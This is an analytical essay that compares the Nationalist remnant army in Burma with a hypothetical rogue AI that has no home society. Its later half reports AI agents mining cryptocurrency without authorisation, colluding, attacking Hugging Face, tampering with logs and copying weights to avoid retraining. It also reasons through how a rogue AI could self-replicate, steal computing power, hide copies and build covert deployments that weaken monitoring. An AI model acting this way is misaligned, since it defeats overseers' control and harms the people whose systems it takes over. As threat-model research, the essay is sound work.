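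Weinstein found that groups with ready wealth, from natural resources or a foreign patron, tend to attract recruits who want quick rewards. Their leaders have trouble disciplining these recruits, and civilians suffer more violence. Groups that start poor have to rely on shared beliefs and local ties, and they attract more committed recruits and usually treat civilians with more restraint.

The Nationalists' conduct matches this finding. They had a valuable crop and foreign patrons, and their soldiers executed headmen and burned villages over opium quotas. Weinstein's explanation fits less well. Many of the men were regular soldiers cut off by their army's defeat, and others were conscripts. The 93rd Division was also already looting Kengtung in the early 1940s, before the American subsidy and the opium boom.

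His argument is more useful for understanding the evacuations. Officers with good opium businesses had reason to stay, so each airlift probably left behind leaders who cared more about the trade than the previous leadership had.

Foreign support can have a similar effect. In *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse* (2014), Idean Salehyan, David Siroky and Reed Wood argue that a rebel group with foreign money needs local goodwill less. Their data on foreign aid to rebel groups and deliberate killings of civilians also indicate that democracies with strong human rights lobbies are more likely to restrain the groups they support, and that a group with several sponsors is harder for any of them to control.

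The Nationalists' divided backers are an example of the last point. In 1953 Washington, Taipei and Phao wanted different things from the army, and none of them took responsibility for how it treated villagers. American democracy did little to change this, because the programme had been secret.

The timing is harder to reconcile with the idea that foreign money made the army indifferent to local people. Complaints were severe in early 1952, when American help was running out, and Lewis was still describing ruined districts in 1957. The soldiers seem to have taken more from villages after losing their sponsor because they had fewer other ways to get food. Foreign money may have helped build an army too large for the hills to support, and villagers then suffered when the money stopped.

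### Why opium alone was not enough

Many studies of civil war treat valuable goods that are easy to smuggle as a cause of rebellion, because such goods give rebels a motive and a means to fight. Buchanan tests a version of this idea by comparing four places that had opium booms and long conflicts after the Second World War: Shan State, Kachin State, northern Laos and northern Thailand. Strongmen who ruled independently of any government became common only in Shan State. They led at least 37 bands there by 1960, and one of them said there were more than 100 armed bands in the hills by the early 1970s.

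The Burmese government was also weak in the Kachin, Karen and Mon areas, but people there formed more centralised rebel organisations, so state weakness does not explain the difference either. Buchanan argues that Shan strongmen rose because opium was available just as war and the end of princely rule had disrupted village life. The successful ones offered villagers what they needed, above all protection from the Burmese army and other predatory forces. Men with similar opium incomes had very different amounts of authority, which is hard to explain if authority depended on money alone.

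Buchanan also draws on the economist Francisco Thoumi's comparison of the Andean countries. Colombia had the smallest share of the region's illegal drug business until the late 1990s but far more drug violence than Peru or Bolivia.

Li Mi's army is a good negative example for Buchanan's argument. It had opium and controlled territory, but it was one of the predatory forces villagers wanted protection from. It could make headmen obey without winning their support, so it still needed outside weapons, refugees and a friendly border. However, Buchanan is explaining political authority, and an army can survive for years without much of it. The Nationalists lasted longer in Burma than one would expect from a theory based only on local acceptance.

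Anderson reaches a similar view by asking why opium has not paid for a lasting rebellion in Tonzang, a remote township near India. He argues that a durable insurgency in Myanmar needs all three of the following: defensible country with an international border, a valuable resource to sell across that border, and a population that it governs and that accepts it as defending a non-Burman people. Tonzang has the terrain and the opium but no lasting insurgency.

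The Nationalists also had the hills and the opium, but they never represented a local people. They still lasted eleven years, so Anderson's rule is too strict unless "durable" means longer than that. Foreign support and Burma's other wars probably made up for part of what they lacked. Duan came closer to meeting Anderson's third condition in Mae Salong, where he governed families from his own army. By then, he lived in Thailand with its government's permission and had no territory of his own to defend.

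## What the case shows about a rogue AI without a home society

Some writers on AI safety cite the sixteenth-century Spanish and Portuguese conquests as evidence that a small force can overpower a much larger society. One objection is that the conquerors had support from Spain and Portugal, while a rogue AI would have no home society. The remnant army can serve as a test of this objection because it survived after losing most of its home government's support. No published work appears to compare the army with AI, so specialists have not yet criticised the comparison.

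### The conquest analogy and the objection to it

In the 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo relied on three cases. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, and Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca Empire from about 1530. Kokotajlo was answering people who thought a new AI would start with so little money and power that it could win only with god-like technology. The conquistadors had useful advantages, but no god-like technology. Their guns took two minutes to reload, and they mostly fought with swords.

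Kokotajlo explains their success partly through diplomacy. A small force wins a fight, gains allies from the victory and uses them in the next fight, so it never has to be stronger than all its opponents together. He estimates that native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army.

The home-society objection accepts this history but denies that it applies to AI:

1. Conquerors and colonists depended on a home society for ships, weapons, men and authority.
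2. A rogue AI would have no home society.
3. A force without a home society cannot get enough of these things elsewhere.
4. Comparisons with conquest therefore overstate the danger from a rogue AI.

Most of Kokotajlo's critics have raised points other than the home-society objection. After the talk, Daniel Filan asked whether armour that Aztec weapons could not pierce was in practice a god-like advantage. Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards had switched to Aztec cloth armour and that the expedition had nearly been destroyed several times. A commenter came closer to the home-society objection by doubting that a conqueror could quickly turn plunder into reinforcements. Cortés could do so because the Spanish colonies in the Caribbean could supply horses, gunpowder and ambitious men.

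Conquerors therefore depended on a home society, although its support is easy to exaggerate. Another commenter pointed out that the Spanish government spent very little on America and that most of the money flowed towards Europe. Spain provided ports, a market and volunteers more than funding.

The case of the remnant army mainly weakens the claim that a force cannot find substitutes for a home society, since opium income replaced most of its treasury funding. But the claim is well supported when it comes to protection, which the army could not buy.

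The army's history also complicates Kokotajlo's account of how a small force gains allies. American weapons drew guerrilla bands to Li Mi before he had won anything in Yunnan. An AI with no state behind it would have to attract partners another way, most obviously by paying them.

Kokotajlo acknowledged that some expeditions failed, guessing that six to twelve parties wandered the Americas, found little and died of starvation or similar causes. The Nationalists neither conquered their target nor starved. A rogue AI could end up in the same position. The likelihood depends on how well it could replace each thing that a home government supplies.

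| Function | Remnant army's substitute | Rogue AI's possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Opium sales and tolls | Online work, fraud or theft |
| Food | Rice from villages and merchants | Electricity |
| Weapons | Foreign gifts, later purchases | Computer chips, rented or stolen |
| Recruits | Refugees and conscripts | Copies of itself |
| Command and purpose | Taiwan, then rival generals | Shared training and messages between copies |
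| Protection | Thailand | Human partners, a host state or concealment |

### Income

The army sold opium, which it carried over the mountains by mule. A rogue AI would mainly have its own labour to sell, but it could sell that to customers anywhere without transporting goods.

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes an AI that can do anything a remote worker can do on a computer. Such systems could earn money, for instance by trading on financial markets, and spend it on hardware to run more copies of themselves. The army similarly spent its opium profits on weapons that protected the next caravan.

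Current AI systems have some of the necessary skills. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied agents, which are AI systems that can run programs and use other tools by themselves. Its *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents at the leading AI companies were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at tasks that called for strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of opponents. Such an AI could do a good deal of paid programming but might be bad at smuggling.

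An AI agent has already diverted computing power to a money-making activity. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for completing tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the alerts kept returning, and their timing matched episodes when the agent was running code. ROME had used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, although no task had called for either action.

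ROME's cryptocurrency mining is weak evidence that an AI could support itself. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of training, and gives no figure for the proceeds and no indication that the agent had any use for them. ROME also used someone else's chips and electricity, and an AI that paid market prices for both would probably lose money. The mining therefore resembled the army's rice levies more than its opium trade, because it made sense only while someone else bore the cost.

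Cryptocurrency may be most useful to a rogue AI as a means of payment. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* points out that cryptocurrency lets agents exchange funds and set up businesses. The Kuomintang army used gold from Thai opium buyers in much the same way.

The running costs are easier to estimate than the income. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives cloud prices for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. A fairly small model needs one GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, and a larger one needs two newer GPUs at $5 to $8 an hour for the pair. Running day and night, the small model would cost about $730 to $1,460 a month and the larger one about $3,650 to $5,840.

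The old American subsidy was worth a little over $60 a month per soldier in today's money. Running a copy of even the small model would cost more than ten times that. But the copy could work without sleep and handle several tasks at once, and one modest programming job a month might cover its costs. Finding customers and collecting payment without a legal identity would be harder, unless a person helped.

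Evidence that an AI could manage the whole process is mostly indirect. RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, separately measured four groups of skills: obtaining resources, copying a model out of its developer's systems, setting it up elsewhere and keeping it running. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families of tasks. Completing all four steps in sequence would be harder, especially while someone was trying to stop the AI.

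### Computing power and copies

A rogue AI would usually get its chips and electricity together, by renting or stealing server time. It would also need its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to run any copy of itself.

Copying themselves is no longer a serious technical obstacle for models whose weights are public. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues told 32 AI systems to create a working copy of themselves on a machine they could already use. Each system had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. One successful model was small enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion weights to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion.

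Pan and colleagues mainly chose models that anyone can download, because a commercial model usually runs only on its developer's servers. An agent built on a commercial model could copy its software to another machine, but the copy would stop working when the company turned the servers off. This matters to the home-society objection because such an agent depends on its developer more completely than Li Mi's soldiers depended on Taiwan. To become independent, it would have to copy the model's weights as well or switch to a downloadable model.

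In 2026, Air and colleagues ran a harder test, in which agents had to break into the target computer before installing a working model there. Qwen3.6-27B, a small public model, succeeded in 33 per cent of the attempts in which it did not refuse the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, though it installed a public model because it had no access to its own weights. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in only 6 per cent. Developers have since released stronger models.

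In one trial, the researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, running on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and successive copies reached Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help, and the researchers then stopped the experiment.

Each copy of the AI took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If every copy could make another at that rate, one would become more than a thousand within five to ten hours. Li Mi's army took about three years to grow sixfold. Each copy also has all the training of the original, while many of Li Mi's recruits had none.

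A thousand copies of a rogue AI would need hundreds of suitable servers, even if some shared a machine. The researchers' targets already had the right GPUs, had simple weaknesses and lacked the defences of a real company's network. The agents also knew where to find them. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably a shortage of GPU servers that an agent could reach and break into. Li Mi had a similar problem in 1951, when he could recruit soldiers faster than he could arm them.

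This shortage makes some well-known estimates of AI populations less relevant to an escaped system. Karnofsky calculates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year. Those copies would run on their developer's computers, nearly all of which an escaped AI would leave behind. At the rental prices above, $1 million a month would pay for only about 700 to 1,400 of the cheaper GPUs.

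An AI that stole computing power would avoid paying rent, but like the army's levies, the theft would give its victims a reason to fight back. Alibaba's firewall detected ROME's mining, but detection can be slow. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before companies discover an intrusion, which is long enough for an AI to copy itself many times. An AI could therefore use stolen servers more easily to spread quickly than to maintain a permanent base.

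In the long term, a rogue AI would depend on chips that it could not make. Only a few companies manufacture the most advanced chips, and governments already restrict their export. The Nationalists could buy rifles in Chiang Mai but not an air force. Similarly, a rogue AI might rent ordinary GPUs for years without getting access to the huge clusters that developers use to train their strongest models.

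An AI also has an advantage over any army in hiding, because soldiers still need food while a stored copy of an AI needs no electricity. The larger public model in the 2026 experiment takes up about 119 gigabytes, so it would fit on an ordinary portable drive and could remain there for years until someone started it again.

### Cooperation between copies

The Nationalist generals had trouble agreeing on a leader after Taiwan stopped appointing one. Copies of an AI might cooperate more easily, since they share the same training and can exchange messages almost instantly.

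An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of what AI agents can do. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them separate. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

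Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack for METR and Redwood Research, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents pressed one another to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something useful, and that several volunteered. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained commands that an agent had disguised.

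Staying united was easier for the agents than for the Nationalist generals, because the agents were all taking the same test and wanted to cheat on it. Cotra found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the test was scored. Their behavior doesn't show whether copies would stay united for months without enough servers for all of them.

There is also little evidence that current systems would try to live independently without a specific trigger. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate itself in its evaluations, even though models' measured ability to do so rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. In one artificial experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model copied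 its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control group. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

The agents in July were trying to get a better score on a test that OpenAI had set up and was running. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that AIs have already broken into other systems and out of containment, but considers full escape and the infiltration of an AI company from inside still hypothetical.

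### Partners, host states and hiding places

The army's most serious weakness was in protecting itself, and a rogue AI would probably have the same weakness. The Nationalists used hills and borders to escape stronger armies, whereas a data centre has an address, an owner and a power supply that someone can cut off. An AI could spread its copies across several countries so that no single government could shut them all down, but each copy would still run on a machine that somebody owned.

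Karnofsky suggests several ways round this problem. An AI could recruit people through deception, threats or genuine promises, and have them rent servers and property in their own names. The authorities might then struggle to recognise the site as an AI's headquarters. He also thinks an AI could make a deal with a government, or become dangerous enough that others would hesitate to attack it.

The army's experience suggests that paid partners are useful but unreliable. The army lost Phao's protection because of a power struggle in Bangkok that had little to do with the army itself. A person renting servers for an AI could likewise get arrested, demand more money or report the AI to the police. The AI's best defence would be to have many partners, as the Nationalists did when they found other buyers after 1957. An AI could search for partners in every country at once, a considerable advantage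 over an army confined to one border.

A rogue AI would be safer with a host state, but the state would expect something in return, as Thailand did when it sent the Third and Fifth Armies to fight communists. A government might shelter a rogue AI to get a more capable system than its own companies could build. An AI that accepted such terms would give up some of its independence.

Thailand only had to watch two mountain camps. A government that sheltered an AI would find it much harder to know whether copies had left its territory. It would also rely on the AI's usefulness while trying to limit what the AI could learn about the host's computers. The host might therefore have less control over the AI than Thailand had over Duan and Li.

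Other countries would press the host to give up the system, but they might not succeed for a long time. Thousands of Nationalists were still in Burma seven years after the United Nations told them to disarm or leave. Governments might act faster against an AI if they thought it endangered them directly, but a host that profited from the system would have reason to delay, as Taiwan did.

A rogue AI's most secure hiding place may be inside the company that built it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a "rogue deployment" as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against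 a determined effort to shut it down.

These are the best published findings on the question, although the companies could redact information and could have withdrawn from the study without public notice. The findings describe models from early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to remove within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the study late in the year.

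After the July attack, Cotra predicted that agents would probably be able to establish a covert and lasting rogue deployment within six months. In the scenario she fears, the agents weaken the company's monitoring and draw newer, more capable models into the group. The company keeps handing them its work until they control its operations and the development of future AI. Governments and armed forces that depend on these systems would then be vulnerable too.

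This scenario is a forecast, and several of its steps have never happened. But it gives a reason to doubt the premise that a rogue AI would have no home society, which the remnant army's history does not. The AI company would supply chips, electricity, money and improved models while believing that the system was still working for it. The nearest parallel in the army's history is Operation Paper, which one part of the American government ran without telling its own diplomats in Rangoon, although in the AI case nobody in the company would need to know that it was supporting a rogue system.

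### Whether survival would be enough

The army's failure in Yunnan is a good reason to doubt that an illicit income leads to power. Burma also built up a far larger force while the Nationalists were living on opium income. By this reasoning, a rogue AI that could pay for its servers might be a lasting criminal problem without ever being able to take over a country.

A rogue AI without a home society could still do a great deal of harm, as the Nationalists did to the villages around them. If it supported itself through fraud or extortion, it could hurt many people while remaining far too weak to govern them.

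A rogue AI could become more capable while it waited, whereas the Nationalists' soldiers grew old and their rifles did not improve. The AI could adopt better public models as they appeared, and Air and colleagues mention switching models as one way for it to reduce its hardware needs. It might also do its own research. An AI that could achieve little in its first year might therefore be much more dangerous in its third.

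The growth of a rogue AI's population would depend on whether each copy earned more than it cost to run. If each copy earned twice its monthly rent and spent the surplus on a server for another copy, the population would double every month, and one copy would become about a thousand in ten months. If copies earned less than their rent, the population would shrink unless the AI stole computing power. The army's income was limited by the supply of opium. The market for computer work is much larger, but a growing population of AIs would attract more attention and compete with legal AI systems offering the same services.

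Defenders would be improving too. They would have the same public models, as well as stronger private ones and far more hardware, so waiting would help a rogue AI only if it gained on them. That could happen if attacking computer systems became much easier than defending them, or if its opponents were busy with other conflicts. The Nationalists were able to stay in Burma as long as they did largely because their opponents had other conflicts to fight.

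Switching to a newer model from another developer could also change a rogue AI's aims. The Nationalists' aims changed more slowly, as men who had meant to return to Yunnan ended up fighting for Thailand. A rogue AI could avoid this by keeping its original weights, but it would then fall behind as other systems improved.

A surviving rogue AI is therefore most dangerous when it can share in its developer's growth. An AI running on rented servers could expand only as fast as it earned money and found hardware. One hidden inside a leading company, as in Cotra's scenario, would gain from every new data centre and every better model the company built.
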